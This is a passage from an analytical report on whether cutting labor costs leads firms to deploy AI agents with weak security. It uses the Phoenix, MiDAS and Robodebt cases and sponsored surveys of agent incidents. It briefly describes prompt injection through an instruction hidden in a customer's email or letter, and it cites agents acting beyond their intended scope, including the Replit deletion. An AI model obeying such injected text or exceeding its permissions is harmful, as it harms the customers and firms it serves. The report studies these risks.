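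### How Phoenix's managers cut the project to fit its budget

In 2012 IBM, the main contractor, told the department that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and implement. The Treasury Board, which controls government spending, had approved $155 million three years earlier. The $119 million gap equaled about 20 months of the expected savings. The three executives responsible for Phoenix did not ask for more money. They removed or deferred more than 100 important pay functions, left some others untested, assigned fewer people to the project, and cut the time between the two launch stages from seven months to two.

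One of the missing functions was retroactive pay, such as the money the government owes an employee who has been filling in for a manager. The executives planned to add these functions after all 101 departments and agencies had moved to Phoenix. Until then, advisors would have to do the work by hand, although the plan to employ fewer advisors assumed that software would do it.

The department had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department first. In June 2015 the executives canceled the pilot because the system was unstable and had major defects, and because rescheduling it would have delayed the launch. Given those defects, they should have postponed the pilot rather than launch everywhere without one.

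The auditors later examined 111 of the 984 functions that the department had identified as necessary for the launch. Thirty were not in the system when departments started using it. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests. The department had not retested them, and nobody had tested Phoenix as a whole.

Fourteen departments and agencies reported significant concerns about Phoenix in January 2016. On February 11, less than two weeks before the first stage of the launch, the consultancy Gartner warned that the system might not pay people accurately or on time. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay arrangements and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider Gartner's findings before the launch. A week after the warning, they told the deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant, that everything was ready.

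The deputy minister had no independent information to check this against. The department's internal auditors had planned four audits of Phoenix but did none. Another outside review concluded that Phoenix was ready, but the executives had authority over the reviewers and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project.

At a briefing in January 2016, officials also told senior civil servants that a delay would be risky, partly because the government lacked the money and the pay advisors to keep the old system running. The officials were arguing for a launch they had already planned, so they may have exaggerated. Still, the job cuts had made waiting, which is normally the safe choice, look dangerous. The hypothetical firm would face the same problem if it dismissed its refund team before the security review was finished.

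### Security risks left until after the launch

The department took on security debt with Phoenix. It knew that the system had high security risks, including unauthorized access to information, but did not expect to deal with them until December 2016, about ten months after the first departments started using it.

The department also launched Phoenix without completing the final privacy assessment, although a preliminary one in March 2012 had identified four high risks and six moderate ones. The auditors found that Phoenix did not meet the requirements of government policy, which aimed, for example, to prevent managers from opening the personal files of employees they were not responsible for. After the launch, Canada's Privacy Commissioner reported numerous breaches of employees' information. The auditors do not trace those breaches to particular risks in the 2012 assessment, so finishing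 the work would probably, but not certainly, have prevented some of them.

The department did not tell most other departments about the remaining security and privacy risks because it considered the information too sensitive or incomplete. Those departments were supplying their employees' data but could not object to the risks or help reduce them, and the employees had even less say.

The recovery plan was weak too. The department finished it less than two weeks before launch and never tested it. The plan mostly covered what to do if Phoenix stopped working, not what to do if it kept running and paid people the wrong amounts. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem, but the plan did not explain how they would fix it or who would be responsible.

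The auditors concluded that the executives had put schedule and budget ahead of functionality and security. The evidence of such a choice is clearer here than in any of the AI agent incidents described earlier. But the budget was for building Phoenix. Saving on pay advisors was a main purpose of the project, and the auditors did not find that the executives had postponed security work to start saving sooner.

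### What Phoenix cost, and who does the work now

By June 2017, outstanding pay requests at the Pay Centre had reached about 494,500, five times the number just before the launch. About 51% of employees had an error in their April 19, 2017, paycheck, up from 30% a year earlier. Unresolved errors totaled more than $520 million in overpayments and underpayments. The department had taken four months to recognize that the problems were serious, even though the people affected were government employees who could see their own pay.

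The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat estimated that the government had spent $360.6 million on unplanned costs by March 2018, two years after the launch. That was three times the $119 million the executives had declined to ask for. The Secretariat thought stabilizing the system could take about five more years.

It has taken longer. In June 2025 a senior official put the cost of fixing the problems at $5.1 billion (Duggan, 2025, *Fixing Phoenix payroll problems cost Ottawa $5.1-billion, says federal official*), about 73 times the annual saving the government had expected. It is unclear whether this includes damages paid to employees, which had reached about $711 million according to GPA's *[Canada] Phoenix payroll compensation bill rises to $711M*. The $5.1 billion excludes spending since June 2025, so the total is now higher, but the exact amount is not known. The union PSAC says in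 *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix* that the Treasury Board has recommended ending public reporting of these costs.

The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)* lists $937.5 million in spending. Of this, $166.3 million paid for regular payroll work that any system would require. The remaining $771 million is eleven times the yearly saving the government had expected. That remainder includes $316.2 million for extra capacity at the Pay Centre, satellite offices and client support, and $146.1 million for additional pay staff and similar costs in departments.

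Spending on extra capacity rose 40% in two years, from the $225.6 million reported in the Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2022–23 ($ millions)*. Part of the increase may reflect a deliberate effort to clear old cases before the government replaces Phoenix.

People have restored most of the missing checks. The government hired and trained more pay advisors and introduced bulk processing and more automation. By March 2026, the number of transactions waiting at the Pay Centre had fallen 65% from its 2018 peak, to 206,000, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). But 92,000 of those were more than a year old. In the most recent month, ten years after the launch, advisors processed 79,000 transactions by hand, about three-quarters of the total, and automation handled the other 25,000.

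The department reports that pay accuracy averaged 98.4% in 2025, while the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. These figures can both be roughly right, because each employee is paid many times a year. If 98.4% of payments are correct and errors occur at random, an employee paid every two weeks has about a 34% chance of at least one error in a year. A firm could overlook this effect when it uses an agent, and take a low error rate per action as proof that few customers are affected.

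The government has chosen a system called Dayforce to replace Phoenix. The build was 51% complete at the end of 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*. As of May 2026, the department planned to begin testing across the government that summer and have the first three organizations using Dayforce in 2027–28. The preliminary cost estimate is about $4.2 billion, excluding departments' own transition costs. The government has already spent nearly $350 million developing the replacement, according to PIPSC's *Ten years after Phoenix*, a summary of a union's report.

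The auditors also found that the department was not planning to measure whether Dayforce would reduce the cost of processing pay. It has since agreed to do so.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $47 million. The state expected MiDAS to handle claims more cheaply and catch more fraud. Press accounts report that the agency cut about a third of its staff, roughly 400 people, at around the same time. It is unclear how much these cuts saved.

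MiDAS compared what unemployed people had reported with their employers' records. If the two did not match, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. If the person did not answer within ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without any employee reviewing it. The person then had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times that amount.

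The software caused some of the mismatches. It could spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March appeared to have worked in March too. An experienced investigator could have resolved this by asking the employer for the dates.

Suspected fraud cases rose to about five times their previous number. Actual fraud among Michigan's unemployed had presumably not risen that much, so the increase should have been a warning, but the agency had fewer people available to look into it. In April 2015 claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued.

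The agency later reviewed its decisions. Of the first 22,427 fraud findings it checked that the computer had made alone, 20,965, or 93%, involved no fraud. That rate applies only to this batch, not to all claims or all fraud findings, though people often quote it as the error rate of MiDAS. The complete review, which covered October 2013 to August 2015, found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part.

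The 44% is in some ways the more worrying figure, because it means nearly half of the accusations that a person had some part in were still false. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, although the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways too. If employees mostly accepted what the system presented to them, a firm's report that its agents have "a human in the loop" may be very little assurance that errors are caught.

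MiDAS also had security problems. Michigan's auditor general found weaknesses in its access controls in 2016. The following year the state disclosed that a software update had let some users at outside payroll companies see the Social Security numbers and other personal information of up to 1.9 million workers. These problems did not cause the false accusations, and any connection with the staff cuts is unproven.

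In August 2015 the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings alone and gave the decision back to employees. It refunded about $21 million after its review. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action by people whose money it had wrongly seized. By then some of them had waited nine years, and a few had gone through bankruptcy.

### Australia's Robodebt

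Robodebt was a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. In its 2015 budget, the Australian government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures that included the scheme. Most of the savings were to come from repayments by welfare recipients, not from spending less on wages. But the plan depended on removing human work, because the government could not have afforded enough investigators to pursue so many people.

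Before Robodebt, officers who found a mismatch between someone's tax records and reported income investigated it, for example by asking the employer for payroll records. They handled about 20,000 such cases a year. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves.

The central fault was a calculation called income averaging. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across 26 fortnights. A student might earn A$26,000 by working half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then correctly claim benefits while out of work. Averaging would assign the student A$1,000 in every fortnight. The student would seem to have hidden that income while on benefits, and would get a bill for money they didn't owe. Averaging is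 accurate only for people with steady earnings, which many people on welfare don't have.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The report found that officials had received internal advice in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention this problem. Holmes also remarked on how rushed the rollout was and how little interest there seemed to have been in whether the scheme was legal.

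Further warnings came after the launch. Recipients and welfare groups complained publicly from late 2016, and in 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts that relied on averaging. The department kept sending bills and did not appeal those rulings; an appeal would have led to a court test of the whole scheme. It continued to use averaging as the sole basis for a debt until November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that such a debt was unlawful. By then it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

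Forecasts of the scheme's savings reached A$4.7 billion at one point. According to the Royal Commission, the scheme saved about A$406 million but cost about A$971 million to run and then unwind, for a net loss of A$565 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission also heard from the families of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

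The main safeguard that returned was a requirement for evidence. After November 2019, officials needed payslips, bank statements or other evidence beyond an average before they could claim that a person owed money. This was slower and close to what officers had done before 2015.

### The limits of arguing from past failures

Inquiries cover disasters far more often than successes, so they can mislead readers about what causes disasters. Suppose 100 agencies automate a service. Seventy cut experienced staff before the launch, 30 keep them, and one in ten projects in each group fails badly. Seven of the ten failures would then involve early staff cuts, even though the cuts made no difference. Phoenix, MiDAS and Robodebt can show how such projects fail, but not how often they fail or whether they would have succeeded with more staff.

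Phoenix might well have failed even without the staff cuts. IRPP's *Ending the IT Megaproject Curse* (2026), a memo from a Canadian research institute, argues that massive federal IT projects routinely fail and that the government should break them into smaller ones. In May 2026, the department's deputy minister blamed the failure on underestimating how hard it would be to reorganize the staff and introduce new software at the same time. Advisors in Miramichi were handling fewer files than their predecessors months before anyone used Phoenix, which is the best evidence that the staffing changes mattered in their own right, but it doesn't settle how much of the later damage came from the cuts.

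Governments have no competitors in payroll or welfare, so fear of a rival can't explain the haste. Fixed budgets and promised savings were apparently enough to cause it, which suggests that firms could feel the same pressure even in a market with little competition. But customers can leave a firm that treats them badly, while welfare recipients can't switch to another government. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts within about a month, whereas Robodebt continued for years after the first complaints. The threat of losing customers works less well for security, since customers can't leave over a leaked database until somebody finds the leak.

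Phoenix, MiDAS and Robodebt also differed from AI agents in that they followed fixed rules, so a faulty rule harmed thousands of people in the same way. Officials could identify the affected cases once they accepted that the rule was wrong. An AI agent might cope better with an unusual case, such as a worker with irregular earnings, but its mistakes may also vary from case to case, which makes them harder to find afterwards. A customer might also get a refund agent to pay out money by hiding an instruction in a letter, which could not have worked on Robodebt.

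The most serious limit of these cases as evidence about security debt is that they were mainly failures of accuracy and fairness. In Michigan and Australia, the systems did most of their damage while working as their owners intended, with no attacker involved. Only in the Phoenix case is there detailed evidence that managers left security weaknesses in place to meet a budget and a deadline. Security was one of many things they cut, along with pay functions, testing and access for employees with disabilities. This fits the idea that managers under pressure postpone any work the system can launch without, but it is a single case.

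Canada and Australia both counted on savings before they knew that their systems worked, and this order of events is the part most likely to apply to AI agents. Canada kept its forecast of $70 million a year even after removing more than 100 functions and learning that its advisors had become slower. Once a budget includes the savings, a manager who asks for more time also needs someone else to find the money.

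Losing experienced people then makes the failure harder to notice and repair. This was clearest in Canada, where new advisors faced a growing backlog with a system that could not do part of the work. Michigan's agency had fewer people to question a sudden rise in fraud findings. An organization can also lose the benefit of its experts without dismissing them. The department behind Robodebt still employed people who could investigate a debt but no longer required them to do so before it sent the bill. Uber similarly kept hundreds of operators but put only one in each test car.

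Canada has learned some of these lessons and will run Phoenix and Dayforce side by side while departments move across in groups, although this costs more. A "big bang" launch would have moved about 350,000 people at once, according to The Canadian Press' *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025). Gartner had recommended the same precaution in 2016, but the executives launched Phoenix without considering its advice.

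The schedule is under pressure again. In January 2026 the department moved the deadline for having everyone on Dayforce from 2034 up to March 2031, partly to shorten the time it pays for two systems. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada warned that this could leave less time to test the system and to clear old errors before they carry over into it. Pringle (2026) reports in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the government plans to spend $1 billion on adopting AI while it cuts the public service by 10% by 2029. Job cuts can create more pay transactions because someone has to process each departure, so the auditors told the department to allow for this in its plans for the backlog.

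## How far the evidence ties weak security to labor saving

Auditors had Phoenix's internal records, but no outsider has had similar access to many firms that deploy AI agents. Researchers must therefore infer those firms' motives, mostly from surveys on other subjects.

The argument that saving on wages weakens security depends on three claims: firms often secure agents poorly, haste makes this worse, and the wish to save on wages causes the haste. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

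Evidence of poor security comes from surveys, incidents such as the Replit deletion, and some technical data. According to a 2026 report summarized on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog, 81% of organizations that deploy AI software packages have at least one known vulnerability, and 99.9% of alerts with an available fix remain unpatched. These figures appear to come from scans of cloud systems rather than opinions, but they cover AI software in general, not only agents.

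Most of the evidence on haste is self-reported by managers. In the October survey that Zorz describes, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. People tend to agree with survey statements, so the true share may be lower.

*How AI is Changing Security Risks* describes a comparison by Netwrix, which sells data and identity security. Netwrix found that 43% of the organizations moving fastest on AI reported a breach in the past year, compared with 11% of those where AI had not significantly expanded automation or access. But the fast movers may also be bigger firms with more systems to attack, and the comparison does not show that attackers got in through the AI. Firms do not always rush ahead, either. SecureWorld reports that 68% of organizations in the survey for Cequence said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment.

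Nobody appears to have directly measured how wanting to save on labor affects security. The closest evidence comes from studies of related decisions, such as cutting costs to meet an earnings target.

### Why incident rates range from 65% to 88%

The yearly incident rates publicized by firms that sell agent security include 65%, from the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, and 88%, from Gravitee's survey. Other surveys report both lower and higher figures. In NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), one in five security leaders reported a breach involving an agent. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports that 98% of organizations had experienced a disruptive incident.

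| Sponsor | Who answered | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 160 security and data leaders | Breach involving an agent | 20% |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Incident related to an agent | 65% |
| Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | Action outside the agent's intended scope, harmful or not | 65% |
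| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | AI security issue or warning sign | 75% |
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives | Security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| Rubrik | 804 business executives | Disruptive incident involving an agent | 98% |

The rates are mostly higher in surveys with broader definitions. Gravitee's survey counts even suspected cases, and Illumio's counts even warning signs. The Cequence and Rubrik figures are not limited to the past year, which alone should make them higher.

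Narrower definitions of harm produce more similar survey results. In the Cequence survey, 29% of organizations suffered measurable harm. In Token Security's survey, 61% reported data exposure and 35% reported financial losses. If those percentages cover only organizations that had an incident, about 40% of all respondents had data exposed and 23% lost money. An estimate that agents have harmed 20% to 40% of organizations is therefore a better starting point than 88%, though it still relies on sponsored surveys.

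Even that estimate is far above the data breach rate recorded in some older research. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) counted 938 breaches at more than 5,000 US hospitals between 2005 and 2013, or about 2% per hospital per year. Hospitals may have missed or failed to report some breaches, but much of the difference probably comes from what counts as an incident in the surveys.

The choice of respondents also matters. Gravitee's respondents worked at banks and other firms with at least 250 employees, according to its *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*. Rubrik's all worked at organizations that had agents in operation and annual revenue of at least $500 million. Large firms have more agents, and each additional agent makes an incident more likely. If every agent independently has a 5% chance of an incident in a year, 64% of firms with 20 agents will have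 at least one, as will 87% of firms with 40 agents. Differences in the number of agents per firm could therefore produce the whole range from 65% to 88%, even if every agent were equally safe.

All seven sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they asked about. Rubrik, for example, sells software for recovering from failures and undoing agents' mistakes. The study it supported concluded that incidents are inevitable and that firms should prepare to recover from them. That conclusion may still be right, but a sponsor has little reason to publicize a survey that found few problems.

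Gravitee also uses its survey to estimate that large US and British firms have three million agents, 47% of which are not actively monitored or secured. Its press release, carried by CIO Dive, says "more than 1.5 million" agents are at risk of going rogue. But 47% of three million is 1.41 million, and an unmonitored agent may be harmless.

Surveys can also undercount incidents because respondents report only what they noticed. In Zenity's survey, 44% of respondents had little or no confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A firm that improves its monitoring may find more incidents and look less secure than a firm that never checks.

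### Why a missing control proves little

Surveys of breached firms have a different weakness. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 firms suffer a breach, and 92 of those 100 lacked a certain access control. This sounds like strong evidence that the control prevents breaches, but it depends on how many of the other 900 firms lacked it too:

| Other firms without the control | Breach rate without it | Breach rate with it |
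|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 92% | 10% | 10% |
| 98% | 9% | 31% |

The figure of 92 out of 100 is consistent with three different results, depending on how many of the other firms lacked the control. If half lacked it, firms without it were about ten times as likely to suffer a breach. If 92% lacked it, the control made no difference. If 98% lacked it, firms with the control were more likely to suffer a breach.

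The same doubt applies to IBM's finding that 92% of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, because every organization in its study had suffered some kind of breach.

People made the same mistake about outsourcing when they blamed it for breaches without a comparison group. Nearshore Americas, a trade publication, cites a 2013 report by the security company Trustwave that linked 63% of 450 breaches to outside IT providers. That figure doesn't show that outsourcing makes breaches more likely, because we don't know how many unbreached firms also used such providers. Experian's *Secure Your Outsourcing Practices to Prevent Data Breaches* (2013) reports that 65% of companies that outsourced work had suffered a breach of consumer data, but gives no rate for companies that did the work themselves.

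*IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017) found the opposite among US universities. After correcting for the fact that universities choose whether to outsource, it found that those that outsourced their information security were less likely to suffer a breach. This is a good reason to distrust the raw percentages, but it doesn't show that outsourcing in general is safe, because handing security to specialists is different from handing refunds to the cheapest supplier.

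Even a large difference between firms with and without a security control wouldn't prove that the control works, because careful firms tend to take other precautions too. A firm can also have a control and hardly use it. Roddel (2018), in *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, reports that the hospitals studied by Angst and colleagues did not have fewer breaches when they used more security systems. The researchers distinguished hospitals that adopted security practices in substance from those that adopted them symbolically.

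There is better evidence that checking IT controls reduces breaches. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025) uses inspections by the US regulator of auditors, which sometimes find that an audit firm tests its clients' IT controls poorly. When auditors improved their testing, their clients became significantly less likely to suffer a breach. The clients had not chosen the inspections, so their caution is unlikely to explain the result.

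### Other reasons for weak security

Firms could secure agents poorly for reasons unrelated to wages. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Main cause | Where weak security should be most common |
|---|---|
| Saving on wages | Agents that replace people, especially where the payroll saving is large |
| Competition for speed | Markets with many rivals, whether agents replace staff or assist them |
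| Unsafe product defaults | Users of particular products, until the supplier changes the default |
| No settled practice | Early adopters, with improvement as standards spread |
| Shortage of security staff | Firms with unfilled security jobs, whatever their agents do |
| Employees acting alone | Agents that no manager approved, whose savings are in nobody's budget |

Economist Enterprise blames competition for the rush to deploy agents. In its survey, 90% of executives said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. Firms may be competing partly to save on wages, since a rival with lower labor costs can cut its prices. That makes competition and labor saving hard to separate as explanations. But the rushed launch of Phoenix shows that haste doesn't require competition.

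Product defaults clearly mattered in the Replit case, where the supplier gave the agent access to live data and later changed the default. They may matter more widely. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, surveyed more than 800 developers and decision-makers, and 45% said their biggest challenge was ensuring that tools were secure and ready for business use. Docker has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells such tools.

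Firms may not yet know how to secure agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that engineers designed most identity systems for humans, not for software that acts continuously on its own. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so organizations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Inexperience can explain why agents have broad access at launch, but it is a weaker explanation for why they still have it a year later.

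Security teams are also short of money. Korn Ferry's *A New Threat for Cybersecurity Leaders?* reports that companies raised their security budgets by only about 4% on average in 2025, the smallest increase in five years, while pressure from senior executives to spend on AI reduced hiring. If a firm leaves security jobs vacant to pay for its agents, it is also saving on labor, though not in the jobs the agents take over.

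Employees acting alone seem to be a growing factor. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 43% of incidents involved AI that employees used without approval, up from 20% a year earlier. An employee may use an unapproved agent to save effort, but a firm that didn't know about those savings can't have skipped a review to get them sooner.

Saving on wages may not be a common motive. Docker found that productivity and efficiency drove agent adoption, not cost reduction. However, developers may not know what their finance department has promised, and higher productivity can lead to job cuts later.

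TechRepublic's *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals* is harder to dismiss. It reports that employment rose at the firms that adopted AI most intensively, including in customer service, and that the difference grew over 12 to 18 months. This may be because growing firms buy more AI. Still, a firm adding customer-service staff does not fit the example of the firm that replaces its whole refund team.

### Studies of autonomy, layoffs and cost cutting

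*How Human-AI Decision Rights Shape Cybersecurity* (Srinivas and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to comparing firms that replace staff with firms that assist them. The study used a language model to classify job postings, distinguishing an autonomous AI strategy from an advisory one, and linked the results to data on 3,006 US firms. An autonomous strategy increased the risk of a data breach, while an advisory strategy reduced it. Deeper deployment strengthened both effects. Stronger AI governance further reduced the risk with advisory AI but did not offset the added risk from autonomous AI.

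The wage argument predicts this, since an agent needs some autonomy to replace anyone. But a firm might also want autonomy because it needs responses at night or faster than a person can give them. Wide access could make autonomous agents dangerous even if the firm took its time and kept all its staff. To isolate the motive, researchers would have to compare autonomous agents at firms that cut jobs with those at firms that didn't.

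Jun (2026), in *Disaggregating AI Disclosures*, compared what US-listed companies wrote about AI in their annual reports with their later breaches. Of seven uses of AI, customer engagement had the strongest association with breaches. Firms often try to save labor in customer service, but AI systems used there also have access to personal data and receive messages from strangers. That exposure could explain the result at least as well as labor saving does.

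Companies seem to recognize some added risk. *Data as liability*, which covers about 84,000 annual filings, found that AI adoption was associated with roughly 5% more attention to the risk of data breaches. But writing about a risk costs much less than reducing it, so the added attention may not mean better security.

Research on layoffs provides even less evidence. *The Impacts of Layoffs Announcement on Cybersecurity Breaches* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2024) discusses four hypotheses about how layoffs might affect breaches but does not test them. In August 2024, the researchers planned to spend much of the next school year testing them, according to IT Brew's *Binghamton team looks for correlation between layoffs and data loss* (2024). No published study appears to track firms' breach rates before and after layoffs.

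Binghamton University's *Are mass layoffs and data breaches connected?* also proposes a different mechanism from the one that matters most for agents, which is the loss of people who check the work. It describes angry employees who still have access after learning that they will lose their jobs, and outsiders who want to punish the company. If breaches rose after layoffs, the cause could be revenge or the loss of those checks. Researchers could partly separate the two by looking at who caused each breach and whether the attacker used a former employee's account.

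The best evidence that financial pressure weakens security predates the current wave of AI. Chen, Li and colleagues studied US firms from 2005 to 2017 in *The impact of managerial myopia on cybersecurity* (2024). Firms that made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice, were more likely to suffer a data breach. Firms that appeared to be cutting to meet short-term earnings targets accounted for most of the association. *Interim dollar gains, cybersecurity pains*, by Chong, gives software, recruitment and training as examples of what shortsighted managers underfund.

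The association was stronger where executives had more short-term equity incentives, which suggests that managers' private interests play a role. It was also stronger at firms with large market shares, which counts against competition as the main cause. Firms increased discretionary spending after breaches at similar companies, which is consistent with having previously underestimated the risk.

Chen and colleagues measured broad spending cuts, not cuts to security reviews or savings from automation. A firm in trouble might cut spending and also be easier to attack for some other reason. The study makes it more plausible that managers trade security for this year's savings, but it doesn't show that they do so when they deploy agents.

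### What firms gain by replacing people

A fair comparison also has to count human mistakes. Suppose the hypothetical refund team made harmful errors in 2% of its 10,000 daily cases, or 200 a day. The agent makes 100 and its ten reviewers stop 11, so 89 go through. Customers would be better off with the agent, even though the firm checks only 14% of the agent's work.

People also fall for fraud. Among attacks that used AI in IBM's study, 45% involved deepfake impersonation and another 19% involved AI-generated phishing, according to Baker Donelson. A refund agent that can't take phone calls won't obey a fake voice claiming to be the finance director, but it may obey an instruction hidden in an email. A firm that replaces staff with such an agent therefore trades one fraud risk for another, and nobody has good figures on which costs more.

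Replacing a person also removes someone who could misuse access. Sumantra Sarkar, one of the Binghamton researchers, calls humans "statistically the weakest link" in IT security. But employees also protect their firms. *From Shares to Shields* links wider employee ownership to fewer data breaches and suggests that employees who own shares may work more carefully or monitor one another. Replacing a team with an agent removes any dishonest employees, but also the colleagues who might have noticed them.

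Automation can improve security work itself. IBM found that organizations using AI and automation in security saved an average of $1.93 million per breach, when the average breach cost $4.99 million. The tools probably don't account for the whole difference, since those firms may also have had better staff and bigger budgets. The figure measures the cost of a breach, not its likelihood. It also doesn't measure the risk from agents that do other work, such as paying refunds. A firm could use good security software and still give such an agent far too much access.

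The strongest version of this case concerns average losses. An agent can reduce everyday errors while making a rare disaster worse, because one successful attack can affect thousands of accounts before anyone stops it. At $400 each, the old team's extra 111 errors a day would cost $11.1 million over 250 working days. That is more than the $10 million breach in the launch example, so the agent would be an improvement even if it caused such a breach every year. If each error cost $20 instead, the total would be only $555,000, and a 6% yearly chance of the breach would outweigh it.

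### A study that could settle the question

To test whether wage savings cause weak security, researchers would need records of individual agents, collected before any breach. Each record would include the agent's launch date, the permissions it held and used, the security checks completed, the number of people checking its work, and the wages the firm expected to save. Cloud providers and insurers could supply some of this data, but the expected savings would have to come from the firm.

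To test whether weak security is tied to labor saving, researchers would have to compare agents that replace people with agents that assist them, where both do similar work with the same product. They would have to measure excess access, meaning permissions beyond what the work requires, because agents that replace people need wider access to do their jobs.

Researchers would also need something that changes the wage saving without changing the technology or the attackers. A minimum-wage increase might work, since it makes replacing low-paid staff more profitable. Suppose that, among agents that replace staff, the share launched without a full review rises from 40% to 55% in states that raise the minimum wage, and from 40% to 45% elsewhere. The difference between the two increases, ten percentage points, is an estimate of the effect of the larger saving. If the share rose similarly for agents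 that assist staff in the states that raised the minimum wage, the more likely explanation would be that higher wages had left firms short of money for reviews.

Researchers have used parts of this design before. Temple University's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* describes a study that compared changes at hospitals that joined a data-sharing network with changes at hospitals that did not. Joining cut the likelihood of a breach by 35%. Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, combined records of attacks with data on the security products firms used, and compared attacked firms with similar ones. A study of agents would need to match incidents with controls in the same way, and would also need the data on permissions and wages.

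Skipped reviews and excess access would be better main outcomes to study than breaches, which are rarer and take time to discover. If 2% of firms normally suffer a breach each year and larger wage savings raise this to 3%, researchers comparing two groups would need about 3,800 firms per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer than 400 per group to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in launches without a full review. They should still record breaches for several years, since a skipped review matters only if it leads to harm.

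An experiment on managers would be a cheaper first step. Researchers could show each manager the same proposed launch, randomly vary the monthly wage saving, and ask whether they would complete the security review. Managers might be more careful in a hypothetical case than with their own budgets, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of wage savings.

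## Which measures change the firm's calculation

The hypothetical firm skips its security review because it would spend $1,075,000 to save itself $720,000. A measure changes the decision if it closes that gap of $355,000. Any one of these changes would be enough:

| What changes | In the example | Where the review starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a breach loss the firm bears | 60% | About 90% |
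| Extra premiums or penalties for skipping the review, over three years | None | About $355,000 |
| Delay to the launch | 3 months | About 1.9 months |
| Share of the saving the firm can collect during the review | None | About 36% |

A more thorough review would hardly help the firm. Even if it prevented every breach, it would save $1,080,000, only $5,000 more than it would cost.

### Charging the project for its risks

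If a central department pays the ten reviewers, the project's accounts show a saving of $4.8 million a year instead of $3.9 million. Waiting three months then seems to cost $1.2 million instead of $975,000. Charging the reviewers to the project that books the saving corrects both figures at almost no cost.

The firm can also charge projects for breach risk. Suppose the team does the checks in parallel and finishes in 35 working days, so the review costs $625,000 and is worth doing for the firm. A manager whose bonus is 1% of the first year's net saving would still lose $6,250 by doing it. If the firm charges the project $720,000 for launching without a review, skipping the review would cost the manager $7,200, so the manager would also be better off doing it.

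The charge does not help customers. With the three-month review, the firm would have to charge the project more than the firm itself expects to lose, and it has no financial reason to do so.

Charging for repairs can also backfire, because a team that pays for every weakness it reports will probably report fewer. A monthly charge for access is harder to avoid. The firm could charge a team far more for an administrator's key than for one that can only issue refunds under $100. The charge would continue until someone canceled the key, which would also give the team a reason to retire idle agents.

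### Letting staff go in stages

A firm can tie layoffs to the agent passing tests set in advance, such as a maximum error rate on real cases and a successful rollback. The savings start only when the agent passes, so a manager can't cut wage costs sooner by switching it on early. The existing staff also remain available if the agent fails.

Deploying the agent in stages can make the review affordable. Suppose the agent starts with simple cases that need only narrow permissions, and the firm shrinks the team to match while the security staff review the rest. If the simple cases bring in 40% of the saving, the delay costs $585,000. That brings the total cost of the review to $685,000, less than the $720,000 it saves. This assumes that the simple cases carry almost no breach risk, which is plausible for an agent that only tells customers where their orders are, but less so for one that pays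 refunds.

Experienced people may leave as soon as they hear the plan. Paying 90 of them $2,000 each to stay until the tests end would cost $180,000, and the simple cases would then have to provide about 55% of the saving.

The tests may also get easier as the deadline approaches. Phoenix's executives canceled their pilot when the system proved unstable, so whoever promised the savings should not judge the tests.

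### Permissions that expire

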